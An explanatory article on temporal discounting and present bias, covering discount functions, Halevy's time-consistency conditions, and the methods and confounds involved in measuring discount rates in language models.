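# Temporal discounting and present bias in language models

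## Discounting, present bias and time consistency

Temporal discounting means giving a reward less weight the longer it takes to arrive. Someone who takes $100 today over $110 next month values the later $110 at less than $100 today. Economists and psychologists have studied such choices in people for decades, and have also studied them in pigeons. Researchers now put the same questions to language models because people increasingly ask these models to advise on or make decisions whose benefits and drawbacks come at different times. Present bias is a pattern of discounting that gives extra weight to immediate outcomes over all later ones. It can lead a chooser to make a plan and then drop it when the time comes to act, even though only the date has changed.

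Impatience, present bias and time inconsistency are easy to confuse. A chooser can be very impatient without any present bias. A chooser can also show present bias in answers given at one time but never go back on a plan, or go back on plans for reasons unrelated to present bias.

### Three discount functions

A discount function D(t) is the weight a chooser gives now to a reward that arrives after a delay t. The reward's value today is the reward multiplied by this weight. Strictly, the weight applies to the satisfaction money brings rather than to the money itself, but the difference hardly matters for the small sums below.

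The exponential discount function is D(t) = δ^t, where the discount factor δ is the constant share of value that a reward keeps for each further period of delay. With δ = 0.99 a month, a dollar due in a month is worth 99 cents now, and a dollar due in a year about 89 cents. Paul Samuelson introduced this form in a 1937 article. *Decision over Time as a By-Product of a Measure of Utility* points out that he was mainly looking for a way to measure utility, and that choice over time came in almost by accident. In *Time Discounting and Time Preference*, a review of the field, Frederick, Loewenstein and O'Donoghue (2002) add that Samuelson thought it "completely arbitrary" to assume that people really behave this way. Economists adopted the formula anyway, largely because it was simple and looked like compound interest.

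Exponential discounting does not describe people well. In 1981 Richard Thaler asked subjects how much they would want in a month, a year or ten years in place of $15 now. The median answers were $20, $50 and $100, which imply annual discount rates of 345, 120 and 19 percent. No single δ fits those numbers. A curve that drops steeply at first and then flattens fits much better, and psychologists, many of them working with animals, had already been using such curves. George Ainslie suggested D(t) = 1/t in 1975. Richard Herrnstein in 1981 and James Mazur in 1987 proposed the now-standard version, D(t) = 1/(1 + kt), which gives an immediate reward a weight of 1. This is the hyperbolic function, and its steepness depends on k, the hyperbolic rate. The proportional loss per day at delay t is k/(1 + kt), so with k = 0.013 a day, a reward loses 1.3 percent of its value per day at first but only 0.23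 percent per day at a delay of 360 days.

The evidence for hyperbolic discounting is mixed. When Frederick and colleagues plotted the discount factors from published studies against the length of the delays, the factors rose with the delay, as they would under hyperbolic discounting. Once they dropped the studies with delays of a year or less, the correlation was almost exactly zero. In 2001, Daniel Read found that subjects discounted a 24-month wait less than three successive eight-month waits combined, while the rates for the three eight-month waits were about equal. No discount function can produce that result. Dividing a wait into shorter intervals seems to raise the total discount, and a researcher who compares short delays with long ones can mistake this for hyperbolic discounting.

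Economists mostly use a third function, the quasi-hyperbolic one, whose weights for successive periods are 1, βδ, βδ², βδ³ and so on. The present-bias parameter β applies one extra reduction to everything that is not immediate. The function is exponential when β equals 1 and present-biased when β is below 1. Edmund Phelps and Robert Pollak wrote down the formula in 1968 to describe how one generation weighs its own consumption against that of its descendants, and Jon Elster applied it to a single person in 1979. It became standard after 1997, when Laibson's *Golden Eggs and Hyperbolic Discounting* used it to explain how households save. Two years later, O'Donoghue and Rabin's *Doing It Now or Later* coined the term "present-biased preferences" for the underlying tendency. The formula succeeded largely because it keeps most of the easy mathematics of the exponential. An essay on Ainslie's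 website, *"Eyes Open" Self Control*, criticizes economists for choosing it more for that reason than for its fit with experience.

### A reversal, worked through

Suppose an agent with β = 0.85 and δ = 0.99 a month chooses between $100 now and $110 in a month. The $110 is worth 0.85 × 0.99 × 110 = $92.57 to the agent, so it prefers the $100. If both payments are moved back by a year, the $100 is worth 0.85 × 0.99¹² × 100 = $75.34 and the $110 is worth 0.85 × 0.99¹³ × 110 = $82.05, so it prefers the $110. The preference reverses because the extra reduction β applies only to the $110 in the first choice, but applies to both payments in the second and cancels out.

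Here are the present values for all three functions, with months of 30 days for the hyperbolic one:

| Discount function | $100 now | $110 in 1 month | $100 in 12 months | $110 in 13 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential, δ = 0.99 a month | 100 | 108.9 | 88.6 | 96.5 |
| Quasi-hyperbolic, β = 0.85, δ = 0.99 a month | 100 | 92.6 | 75.3 | 82.0 |
| Hyperbolic, k = 0.013 a day | 100 | 79.1 | 17.6 | 18.1 |

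The exponential chooser picks the $110 both times because the later payment is worth 1.089 times the sooner one, however far away the two payments are. The quasi-hyperbolic chooser switches to the $100 only when it becomes immediate, while the hyperbolic chooser switches when it is still about 223 days away. A front-end delay, which adds the same wait to both options so that neither is immediate, therefore removes the quasi-hyperbolic reversal but can leave the hyperbolic one in place.

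Present bias also does not cause a reversal for every pair of sums. With these parameters, a chooser offered $100 sooner reverses only if the later payment is between about $101 and $119. Below that range, the chooser takes the sooner payment however far off both payments are, and above it, the later one. A chooser can be very impatient without being present-biased. With β = 1 and δ = 0.80 a month, a dollar due in a year is worth less than seven cents, but this chooser never reverses, taking the $100 whether it is due now or in 12 months.

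### Stationarity, time invariance and time consistency

The chooser in this example gives both answers on the same day, about two different pairs of dates. The answers do not contradict each other, and the chooser has not yet changed their mind. Frederick and colleagues observe that the well-known demonstrations of reversal all have this form. Researchers assumed that a subject who prefers $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, but $100 now to $110 tomorrow, would take the $100 if brought back to the laboratory 30 days later.

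Three choices illustrate what that step assumes. Today, a person chooses between $100 now and $110 in a month, and also between $100 in 12 months and $110 in 13 months. A year later, the same person chooses again between $100 now and $110 in a month. Halevy (2015), in *Time Consistency*, defines three conditions, one for each pair of answers.

Stationarity holds when today's two answers match, so delaying both rewards by the same amount does not change the choice. Time invariance holds when the answer to "now or in a month" is the same today and a year later, so the choice depends on the delays from the moment of asking and not on the date. Time consistency holds when the two answers about the same calendar dates match, so a chooser who planned a year ago to wait for the $110 does wait.

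Halevy proves that any two of these conditions imply the third. For a single set of questions, each condition requires two of the three answers to match. If the first answer equals both the second and the third, then the second equals the third, and the other pairings work the same way. The full proof makes this substitution for all amounts, delays and dates at once. When there are only two options, the three answers cannot all differ, so a chooser who violates any condition violates exactly two.

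| Chooser | Today: $100 now or $110 in a month | Today: $100 in 12 months or $110 in 13 | A year later: $100 now or $110 in a month | What holds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discounts at a constant 1% a month | $110 | $110 | $110 | All three |
| Has β = 0.85 this year and next | $100 | $110 | $100 | Time invariance only |
| Runs short of cash during the year | $110 | $110 | $100 | Stationarity only |
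| Distrusts the payer until the year has passed | $100 | $110 | $110 | Time consistency only |

Present bias, then, leads to a broken plan only if the bias itself stays the same over time. Economists had mostly assumed that it does, without saying so. Strotz (1956), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, proved the classic result under this assumption: if the weight on a future date depends on its distance from the present, plans survive re-examination only when the discount rate is constant. Strotz distinguished a date's distance from the date itself. A person may look forward to champagne on September 26 because the day is near or because it is a birthday, and only the first reason changes as the day approaches.

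*Why wait?* (Tannira and Bettencourt, 2026) gives a more exact version of the distrustful chooser in the table. It treats discounting as a response to hazard, the chance that a promised reward never arrives. A known, constant hazard gives exponential discounting. If the hazard rate is uncertain, averaging over the possible rates gives a discount rate that falls with delay, and one natural distribution of rates gives exactly 1/(1 + kt), where k is the average hazard. Suppose that average is 0.013 a day. The chooser's answers today then match the hyperbolic row above, including the reversal. But if the promise still stands after 360 days, the chooser has learned that the hazard is probably low, and should now put it at about 0.0023 a day. At that rate $110 in another month is worth $102.9, so the chooser keeps to the plan of waiting for it, even though the original discount curve was exactly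 hyperbolic.

Halevy tested how often people meet some of the conditions but not others by putting the three questions, with real money, to first-year economics students at the University of British Columbia. The students already attended weekly tutorials, so collecting a later payment required no extra trip. Each student worked down lists of choices between $100 at one date and an amount from $99 to $110 a week later. The lists compared the current week with the next, and week 4 with week 5. Four weeks later the students chose again, this time between that week and the next. A student's answer to each question was the amount at which they switched to the later payment.

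Of 117 students in the main experiment, 41 switched at the same amount every time. Only three fitted the textbook account, in which present bias is the same on both occasions. Another 25 gave matching answers on the first day but changed them four weeks later, while 15 gave mismatched answers on the first day and kept to their plan. A test on the first day alone would therefore have missed 25 of the 61 students whose choices were inconsistent over time, and would have raised suspicion about 15 of the 56 whose choices were consistent. Some of this is surely noise, since a student's switching point can vary by a dollar. Ignoring one-dollar differences raises the share of consistent students from 48 to 60 percent. A second experiment, with 59 students who did not know in advance that they would choose again, gave similar results. Shortage of cash probably explains part of the change over time,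 since about a third of the students whose answers varied had chosen the immediate $100 every time in one of the lists.

In *Time consistency and stationarity*, Schwarz raises a philosophical objection to Halevy's framework. Schwarz imagines someone who likes wine occasionally but not daily, who had none yesterday and will have some in nine days. This person wants wine today but does not want wine in ten days. These preferences violate stationarity, yet the person's present and future preferences do not conflict, because on day ten the person will still not want wine. Schwarz concludes that rationality does not require stationarity, and that Halevy's framework relies on an unstated assumption that a reward's value does not depend on what comes before and after it. Halevy explicitly denies making any such assumption. Halevy's proof is sound either way, since it follows directly from the definitions.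 The objection concerns whether wine in ten days counts as the same good as wine today, and it is much weaker for a cash payment, which the recipient can spend at any time.

### Naive and sophisticated choosers

A present-biased chooser may or may not predict the reversal. O'Donoghue and Rabin call the two extremes naifs, who believe their preferences about a future choice will stay the same when the time comes, and sophisticates, who correctly predict their future bias. Their opening example is a choice between seven hours of unpleasant work on April 1 and eight hours on April 15. Asked in February, nearly everyone picks the seven hours. On April 1, a chooser with β = 0.85 compares seven hours now with 0.85 × 8 = 6.8, and puts the work off.

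Foreseeing one's own present bias can shorten a delay without eliminating it. Suppose someone must do a chore once in the next four weeks, and it takes 10 hours in the first week, 11 in the second, 12.1 in the third and 13.3 in the fourth. With β still at 0.85 and no other discounting, a consistent chooser does it in the first week. The naif compares 10 hours now with 0.85 × 11 = 9.35, plans to do it next week, reasons the same way each week, and ends up spending 13.3 hours on it in the fourth. The sophisticate also waits in the first week, but in the second knows that waiting again means waiting until the fourth. Since 11 is less than 0.85 × 13.3 = 11.3, the sophisticate does the chore in the second week.

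If the hours are instead dollars on a voucher that its owner can spend only once, a consistent chooser waits for $13.3, while the naif gives in during the third week and gets $12.1. The sophisticate foresees giving in during the third week, so the second week's $11 looks better than waiting. Foreseeing that choice makes the first week's $10 look better still, so the sophisticate spends the voucher immediately and gets the least of the three. O'Donoghue and Rabin prove more generally that awareness of one's own bias always brings the act forward, which helps when the cost is immediate but can do serious harm when the reward is immediate.

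A sophisticate can also use a commitment device, meaning anything that removes the tempting option in advance. Strotz opens with Odysseus asking the crew to bind him to the mast, and names two strategies for people who expect to disobey their own plans. One is precommitment, and the other is "consistent planning", which means choosing the best plan they will actually follow. In the running example, a chooser who foresees the reversal would pay up to about $6.70 today to have the $100 removed from next year's options. Strotz's examples of commitment devices include Christmas savings clubs that pay poor interest and, from his own life, a nine-month salary spread over twelve months. Laibson's example is the illiquid asset, such as a house or a pension, which the owner cannot turn into spending money on impulse. Illiquid assets made up more than two-thirds of the $28.5 trillion in domestic assets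 that American households held at the end of 1994, though people buy houses for other reasons too.

Demand for such devices is the usual evidence that someone is both present-biased and aware of it, because a naif sees no need for them and a consistent chooser has no need for them. Frederick and colleagues describe a study by Dan Ariely and Klaus Wertenbroch in which executive students at MIT had three papers to write and could set their own deadlines, with a penalty for each day late. They could have set all three deadlines at the end of term, but many chose earlier dates, which risked a penalty and had no benefit except the constraint. Abbring, Daljord and Iskhakov (2025), in *Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, suggest basing measurement on reversals and commitment of this kind, since ordinary choices identify the product βδ well but its two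 factors poorly.

### Where the mistake lies, if there is one

Discounting can be reasonable because the payer may default, the chooser may die or stop wanting the reward, and money received now can earn interest. Frederick and colleagues distinguish these reasons from pure time preference, which is caring less about a satisfaction only because it comes later. The philosopher Derek Parfit defended even pure time preference. He argued that a person's distant future self shares fewer of their present hopes and attachments, and that it cannot be irrational to care less when less of what matters survives. Whether a discount rate is sensible depends on the risks and opportunities the chooser faces, so a high rate is not in itself an error.

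Reversal is harder to defend, because it leaves the chooser worse off by their own standards. Suppose the present-biased chooser of the running example is due $100 in twelve months. They will pay $5 today to swap it for $110 in thirteen months. Twelve months later, they will pay another $5 to swap back, because they value the $110 due in a month at only $92.6, less than $100 now. They have then paid $10 to receive the original $100 on the original date, which a consistent chooser would never do.

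The argument holds only if the chooser has learned nothing relevant in between. If the rent has come due or the payer seems less reliable, taking the $100 is a sensible revision. Some writers dispute the conclusion even when nothing has been learned. Strotz saw nothing "patently irrational" in a person disagreeing with a later self, only in failing to plan for the conflict. He also doubted that either self had the better claim to speak for the person. O'Donoghue and Rabin acknowledge the difficulty but, like most economists, favor the long-run view, which is what the chooser would want when looking at the whole period from a distance. This is a convention about whose preferences count, and it is reasonable when the choice is between a plan and an impulse.

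### How a language model produces an answer

All of this theory is about decision-makers who live through the delay, which a language model does not do. Three facts about how a model works affect what we can infer from its answers.

A language model is a large mathematical function that takes in text and gives a probability for every possible next word or fragment of a word. A surrounding program draws one fragment according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the function again until the answer is complete. The answer is therefore a sample. If a model picks the $110 with probability 0.7, two fresh runs of the same question will give different answers 42 percent of the time, even though nothing that could be called a preference has changed. Operators can make the program take the most likely fragment every time, which mostly removes the variation but also hides how close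 the probabilities of the options were.

A model's weights, the numbers that define the function, are set in training and stay fixed while the model is in use. The model therefore doesn't run short of cash or come to trust the payer more from one question to the next, unless the text mentions such a change. If a developer replaces the model with a newer version, the new version is a different function.

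The model's only record of an earlier answer is text. Within a conversation, the program feeds the whole transcript back in before each reply, including the model's own previous choice. Products that seem to remember a user between conversations typically store notes and put them before the new question. Without that text, a model that chose the $110 a moment ago will answer as if it were being asked for the first time.

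## How the tests are built and how the parameters are estimated

Most tests of language models use an instrument designed for people but ask each question many times. A researcher can ask a model the same question in a hundred fresh conversations and count how often it chooses each option, whereas a person asked twice would mostly answer from memory.

### Forced choices and price lists

The simplest item is a forced choice between a smaller reward sooner and a larger one later. A single answer only bounds the discount rate. Someone who prefers $110 in a year to $100 now has an implied annual rate below 10 percent, and someone who takes the $100 has a rate above it. Researchers narrow the range by varying the amounts and delays. Goli and Singh (2023), in *Can LLMs Capture Human Preferences?*, offered OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 either 1,000 tokens of pretend pay in one month or a larger number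 1 to 36 months after that. They set the larger amount at 1,000 × (1 + i)^(d/12), where d is the extra wait in months and i is an annual interest rate between 5 and 200 percent. With d = 12 and i = 50 percent, the choice is between 1,000 tokens in one month and 1,500 in thirteen. Nine waits and seven interest rates made 63 items, which they asked in 22 languages.

A price list is a column of such choices in which one amount changes step by step. The chooser should switch once, and the indifference point lies between the rows on either side of the switch. *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* (2025) puts eight rows in a single prompt. The later payment is always 20 cents in 4 weeks, while the sooner one, due in 1 week, falls from 20 cents to 13. The first row is an attention check, because both payments are 20 cents and waiting gains nothing.

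*Estimating Time Preferences from Convex Budgets* (Andreoni and Sprenger, 2012) converts a switch into a discount factor with the formula δ ≈ (sooner amount / later amount)^(1/k), where k is the number of periods between the payments, not the hyperbolic rate. Suppose a model chooses 17 cents in 1 week over 20 cents in 4 weeks, but prefers to wait once the sooner amount drops to 16. Its discount factor for the three weeks lies between 0.80 and 0.85, so its weekly δ lies between 0.928 and 0.947. Compounded over a year, this implies an annual rate between 1,570 and 4,680 percent. Much of this absurdity comes from the size of the steps. A model that turns down 19 cents to wait for 20 could have any annual rate below about 143 percent, so this list cannot distinguish a rate of 5 percent from a rate of 100.

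Some tests look for a reversal without estimating a discount rate. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024) pairs a choice about the near future with the same choice moved far into the future, and collects answers on a seven-point scale. It counts a model as a hyperbolic discounter if the model leans towards the smaller reward in the near pair and the larger one in the distant pair. This tests stationarity, since the model gives both answers at the same time. The test can miss a present-biased chooser if the later payment is too large. For example, the chooser with β = 0.85 described earlier would choose the later $150 over the sooner $100 in both pairs.

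### The Kirby questionnaire and the search for a flip

Psychologists often use a fixed set of 27 choices that Kirby and colleagues published in 1999. The sooner payment is always due today. A typical item, which *Does cross-modal discounting generalize to non-WEIRD cultures?* (2025) quotes, is $80 today or $85 in 157 days. Each item corresponds to one value of the hyperbolic rate k, at which the two payments are worth the same. Setting the sooner amount equal to the later amount divided by (1 + k × delay) and rearranging gives

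k = (later amount / sooner amount − 1) / delay.

For $80 now or $85 in 157 days, k is 0.0625/157, or about 0.0004 a day. For $31 now or $85 in 7 days, it is (85/31 − 1)/7, or about 0.25. Someone who waits for the $85 in the second item but not in the first has a k between these values, which differ by a factor of more than 600. The other items have k values within this range.

People's answers are rarely perfectly consistent, so the scoring picks the candidate k that fits the most of the 27 answers. The candidates are the geometric midpoints between neighboring items, because k varies over several orders of magnitude. The geometric midpoint of 0.0004 and 0.25 is 0.01, while the ordinary average is about 0.125. *Stress hormones predict hyperbolic time-discount rates six months later in adults* (2011), for example, follows the standard procedure of scoring small, medium and large rewards separately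 and then taking the geometric mean. In the original study, heroin-dependent patients had a k of about 0.025 and the control group about 0.013, the rate used for the hyperbolic chooser in the earlier table.

The scoring gives every respondent a k, even one who discounts exponentially, so a high k alone is not evidence of present bias.

*Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues, 2026) tests two small open models, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, on the questionnaire. It also searches for the later amount at which each answer flips, keeping the sooner payment and the delay fixed. It uses binary search, which halves the range of possible amounts at every step. Suppose the search for the $31 item starts with a range from $31 to $620. The program first offers $31 now or about $326 in 7 days. If the model chooses the later payment,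 the flip must be at a lower amount, so the program tries about $178 next. Twenty halvings shrink the range to less than a tenth of a cent. A flip at $45 would give k = (45/31 − 1)/7, or about 0.065. The search stops at twenty times the sooner amount. If a model still chooses the $31 at that limit, its k on that item is above 2.7, and the paper records no flip.

Binary search is fast, but it works reliably only if the model's answer flips once. If the model gives one odd answer early on, perhaps because of how it handles a particular number, the search permanently discards the half of the range that contains the real flip.

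### Naming an amount

In a matching question, the chooser names the amount that would make two options equally attractive. Erdem and Ashok (2025), in *Artificial Finance*, asked seven models how large a payment in one year would have to be to match $100 now, and then asked the same about a payment in ten years. They took the wording from a survey that researchers had already run in 53 countries. If X and Y are the two answers, a quasi-hyperbolic chooser satisfies

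100 = βδX and 100 = βδ¹⁰Y.

Dividing one equation by the other removes β and leaves δ⁹ = X/Y. For X = 125 and Y = 270, δ is (125/270)^(1/9), or about 0.918. Putting this back into the first equation gives β = 100/(0.918 × 125), or about 0.87.

The estimate of β depends almost entirely on the one-year answer, X. Lowering X from $125 to $110 while Y stays at $270 raises β from 0.87 to 1.00, which means no present bias. Raising Y from $270 to $300 while X stays at $125 only raises β to 0.88.

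Using simple interest can also look like present bias. A model that adds $25 for each year of waiting, without compounding, would answer $125 for one year and $350 for ten, and the formulas would then give β ≈ 0.90. An exponential chooser who wants $125 after one year would want $931 after ten, but few people or models are likely to name that figure without calculating it. Erdem and Ashok's prompt said that no calculation was needed.

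The formulas can also be used to check published estimates. A δ above 1 requires Y to be smaller than X, meaning that the model wants less for waiting ten years than for waiting one. Erdem and Ashok report a δ above 1 for four models, but the models' median answers in their table run from $100 to $110 for one year and from $150 to $310 for ten, and no combination of these gives a δ above 1. Those four estimates need another explanation, perhaps a calculation error. Their β of 1.13 for Google's Gemini is easier to explain, since answers of $100 and $310 produce that value. A β above 1 here means that the model wanted little or nothing extra for waiting the first year.

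### Dividing a budget between two dates

Andreoni and Sprenger had 97 students divide 100 tokens at a time between an earlier and a later payment, rather than choose one or the other. A token was usually worth 20 cents at the later date and between 10 and 20 cents at the earlier one. The earlier payment came 0, 7 or 35 days after the experiment, and the later one 35, 70 or 98 days after that. Each student divided 45 such budgets. Varying the earlier date makes it possible to detect present bias, because the earlier payment is immediate in some budgets and delayed in others.

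*The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2023) adapted the idea for GPT-3.5. The model divided 100 points between a payment today and one a month later, at 25 randomly drawn exchange rates. The researchers then estimated α and ρ in the utility function αu(x₁) + (1 − α)u(x₂), where x₁ is today's payment, x₂ is next month's, α is the weight on today, and u(x) = x^ρ/ρ. The curvature ρ reflects how much the chooser prefers to spread the money out. At ρ = 1, an extra dollar is always worth the same, and the chooser puts everything on one date. As ρ falls, the chooser divides the money more evenly.

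Suppose a model puts 60 points on today and 40 on next month at every exchange rate. These choices match ρ = 0 (logarithmic utility) and α = 0.6. A payment due in a month then has 0.4/0.6, or 67 percent, of the weight of a payment due today, and this ratio equals βδ for one month. Because every choice is between a payment today and one a month later, the design cannot separate β from δ.

Budget choices also show whether a chooser is consistent. Two choices contradict each other if the chooser picks division A when B was available, and another time picks B when A would have left points unspent. Chen and colleagues used a standard consistency score, which is 1 when a set of choices contains no contradictions. A score of 0.95 means that the contradictions disappear if we shrink each budget by 5 percent when working out which other divisions were available. The score does not measure patience,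 since a model that put all its points on today in every budget would score 1.

### From repeated answers to a discount rate

When a model answers the same forced choice many times, the result is the share of answers that pick one option, such as 36 percent for the later payment. Researchers convert these shares into discount rates in three main ways.

In *LLM economicus?*, Ross, Kim and Lo (2024) asked models to choose between $1,000 after a delay of one month to 50 years and an amount between $0 and $1,000 now. They asked each question 100 times and defined a model's indifference point as the immediate amount at which it chose each option half the time. They then estimated k by fitting the curve 1/(1 + kt), where t is the delay, to these points.

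A logistic fit uses all the shares, including those far from one half. Goli and Singh assumed that the probability of choosing the sooner option is

S^(1/μ) / (S^(1/μ) + L^(1/μ)),

where S and L are the present values of the sooner and later payments, and μ measures noise. When μ is close to zero, the model nearly always picks the option with the higher present value. When μ is very large, it picks at random. Under this formula, the log odds of choosing the later option rise in a straight line with the logarithm of the later amount, and the slope of the line is 1/μ.

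Suppose a model chooses between 1,000 tokens in one month and a larger number in thirteen months. It takes the later payment in 36 percent of runs when that payment is 1,500 tokens, and in 64 percent when it is 2,667. The log odds are −0.575 and +0.575, so the model is indifferent halfway between the two amounts on a logarithmic scale, at 2,000 tokens. Doubling in a year implies an annual discount rate of 100 percent. The log odds rise by 1.15 while the logarithm of the amount rises by 0.575, so the slope, 1/μ, is 2 and μ is 0.5. A less noisy model with the same discount rate and μ = 0.1 would have taken the later payment in about 5 and 95 percent of runs. With a full set of items, a computer searches for the rate and μ that make all the observed answers most probable. The method fails if the amount doesn't affect how often the model takes the later payment, which is why Goli and Singh estimated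 no discount rate for GPT-3.5.

In *EconEvals*, Fish, Shephard and colleagues (2026) fitted a step instead of a smooth curve. The models chose between $100 now and a larger amount after 1 month, 6 months, 1 year or 5 years. Someone who applies a fixed interest rate refuses every later amount below some cutoff and accepts every amount above it, so their share of later choices jumps from 0 to 1 at the cutoff. Fish and colleagues tried every annual rate from 0 to 20 percent in steps of 0.1 and kept the one whose step was closest to the observed shares. Their reliability score is 1 minus the average distance between that step and the observed shares.

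For the one-year delay, they offered every whole-dollar amount from $101 to $120. A hypothetical model might never wait for $104 or less, always wait for $109 or more, and wait in 20 percent of runs at $105, 40 percent at $106, 70 percent at $107 and 90 percent at $108. The best-fitting step from never waiting to always waiting lies between $106 and $107, so the implied annual rate is between about 6 and 7 percent. The model's waiting rates at the four intermediate amounts differ from the step by 0.2, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.1, which add up to 1. Dividing by the 20 amounts gives 0.05, and subtracting that from 1 gives a reliability score of 0.95. A model that answered at random would score about 0.5 on this question, so a score of 0.8 is only about 0.3 above chance.

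The amounts offered limit the discount rates a study can detect. Goli and Singh's interest rates run from 5 to 200 percent, while Fish and colleagues report no rate above 20. If a model refused all of Fish and colleagues' one-year offers, which go up to $120, a rate of 20 percent would fit its answers perfectly, even if it would also have refused $200. Their one-month offers go up to $105 and would identify such a model, because refusing $105 in a month implies an annual rate far above 20 percent. These ranges may explain some of the difference between studies that find patient models and studies that find impatient ones.

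Sampling error falls as the number of runs increases. When the true share is one half, the error is typically about 16 percentage points with 10 runs, 11 with 20 and 5 with 100.

### Putting the questions to a model

The same instrument can produce different numbers depending on how the researcher words the question and collects the answers. These are the main choices in six of the studies:

| Study | Who receives the money | Form of the answer | Repetition |
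|---|---|---|---|
| Goli and Singh | A survey participant paid in tokens | "(1)" or "(2)", or reasoning and then a choice | 100 runs per item for GPT-3.5, 10 for GPT-4 |
| Ross and colleagues | The player of a game | One of two options | 100 runs per item |
| Fish and colleagues | A user | Reasoning and a choice | 20 runs per item |
| Rios-Sialer and colleagues | A persona, such as a 35-year-old with a stable job | "now" or "later", or brief reasoning and then a choice | One run, always taking the most likely words |
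| Erdem and Ashok | The model itself ("your own preference") | A number | 100 sessions |
| Chen and colleagues | A "human decision maker" | A division of 100 points | 100 sets of 25 budgets |

Repeating a question is informative only if the answers can vary. The temperature setting controls how randomly the program picks each next word. Goli and Singh set it to 1, as did Ross and colleagues, so the program picks words according to the model's own probabilities. Erdem and Ashok used 0.7. Chen and colleagues used 0 in their main experiment, which removes nearly all the randomness, so the variation in their data comes mainly from the exchange rates.

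Models tend to favor the option listed first. If the sooner payment always comes first, this tendency looks like impatience. Goli and Singh therefore reversed the order in half the runs, as did Fish and colleagues. Averaging over both orders stops the tendency from favoring either payment, but can make the model look indifferent between them. A model that always picks the first option will take the later payment in exactly half the runs, whatever the amount. Comparing the results from the two orders reveals the problem, as does a reliability score close to 0.5. In a separate test about investments, Rios-Sialer and colleagues also changed the option labels from "a" and "b" to "x" and "y", in case the letters affected the model's choice.

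A model may also decline to choose, saying that an AI has no preferences. To get around this, Goli and Singh inserted a made-up reply before each question in which the model agreed to act as a survey participant. The resulting answers show what the model does once it has accepted the role, and leave out the cases in which it would have refused.

The meaning of an answer depends on who receives the money. A high discount rate would be a sign of good acting if the model is playing an impatient person, but it might be bad advice if the model is choosing for a user. *Intertemporal Preference Steering in Qwen3 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (2026) comes closest to ordinary use, with a user who describes an offer of one sum now or another later and asks which to choose.

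### Separating present bias from impatience

A single matching answer cannot identify β and δ separately, the same difficulty that Abbring and colleagues found with everyday decisions. If a model gives $125 in a year as equivalent to $100 now, then βδ = 0.8. This is consistent with δ = 0.8 and no present bias (β = 1), with β = 0.8 and no other discounting (δ = 1), and with every combination in between. Adding a second delay, as Erdem and Ashok did, makes it possible to calculate both parameters, but only if the quasi-hyperbolic formula is correct for the whole ten years.

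Delaying both payments, known as a front-end delay, works better because β cancels out and the answer depends on δ alone. Suppose a model's answers imply that $100 now is worth the same as $118.80 in a month, but that $100 in month 12 is worth the same as $101 in month 13. The second answer gives δ = 100/101, or 0.99 a month. Dividing $101 by $118.80 gives β = 0.85. Goli and Singh placed the sooner payment a month away in every item to keep present bias out of their estimates. They can therefore measure how impatient a model is, but not whether it is present-biased in the quasi-hyperbolic sense.

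This comparison works only if the immediate option is truly immediate. With human subjects it may not be, because they may have to wait for a check or go to a bank. A model receives no payment at any date, and "now" is only a word in the prompt, so an estimate of β measures how differently the model treats options described with that word.

### Market interest rates

Economists have a more basic objection to all these instruments, which is that subjects who take borrowing into account reveal the interest rates available to them and nothing about their own discount rates (Andreoni, Gravert and colleagues, 2018, *Arbitrage Or Narrow Bracketing?*). Suppose someone who can borrow at 5 percent a year is offered $100 now or $110 in a year. They can choose the $110, borrow $100 today and repay $105 when the money arrives. They then have $100 now and another $5 next year, which is better than $100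 now alone, however impatient they are.

Cohen, Ericson and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring Time Preferences*, add that theories of time preference concern when people consume things, while the experiments concern when they receive money. The two times are the same only for people who spend every payment as soon as it arrives. Andreoni and Sprenger likewise argue that temptation applies to consumption, so a subject with even modest savings has no reason to show present bias when choosing between cash payments.

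The reply to this objection is that people may look at each choice in isolation, without thinking about their bank accounts. Andreoni and Sprenger cite an experiment by Coller and Williams, who told subjects about outside interest rates and how to exploit them. The subjects became only slightly more patient. Annual discount rates above 100 percent are also common in experiments, and most subjects could surely borrow at lower rates than that. So the objection probably does not explain most human answers, though it weakens the link between those answers and time preference. Cohen and colleagues note that measures of time preference explain less than 5 percent of the variation in almost every real-life behavior researchers have tried to predict with them.

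The objection is more serious for language models. They are trained on a great deal of text about savings accounts, mortgages and present values, and can apply a market rate without considering borrowing. At 5 percent a year, $80 grows to $81.70 in 157 days, so a model that compares the Kirby item with a savings account will choose to wait for the $85. That choice implies a k below 0.0004, which is very patient by human standards, although the model has only done a routine calculation. This may well be the right way to answer if the money belongs to a user, and the estimate is then best understood as a financial judgment. Researchers could test for this by stating the interest rate available to the recipient, varying it, and checking whether the model's cutoff changes with it.

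Cohen and colleagues recommend choices about consumption, such as one spoonful of ice cream now or two later, as the most direct measure of discounting. This does not help with a language model, because it does not consume anything.

### Curvature, doubt and familiar questions

Curvature of utility can look like impatience. Suppose someone is indifferent between $80 now and $100 in a year. If every dollar is worth the same to them, δ is 0.80 and the discount rate is 25 percent. If their satisfaction grows with the square root of the amount, δ is √0.8, or 0.894, and the rate is only about 12 percent. They seem more impatient than that because the last $20 matters less to them than the first. Budget allocation deals with this by estimating curvature and discounting together.

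*Intertemporal Preference Steering in Qwen3* (2026) describes a partial check that suits models well. It multiplies both payments by the same factor, which changes the dollar amounts but not their ratio. Eight ratios, twelve delays and eight scale factors make 768 questions. If utility is a power of the amount, as in the square-root example, the scale should not affect the choice. If the answers change, the model is responding to the size of the sums or to particular numbers.

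Doubt about payment has a similar effect. If people with no present bias believe that any delayed payment has a 10 percent chance of never arriving, however long the delay, they will choose exactly as if β were 0.9. Andreoni and Sprenger took several steps to reduce this doubt. They delivered even the same-day payments to the students' campus mailboxes, so that sooner and later money arrived in the same way. They split a $10 participation fee between the two dates, had the students address their own envelopes, and gave them Andreoni's business card in case a check didn't arrive. In a survey afterwards, 97 percent of the students said they trusted the payments to arrive.

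With a model, the researcher can only state in the prompt that the payment is certain. This is worth doing because models mention the risk unprompted. When Goli and Singh asked GPT-4 to explain its choices, its explanations focused more on risk and uncertainty as the gap between the payments grew.

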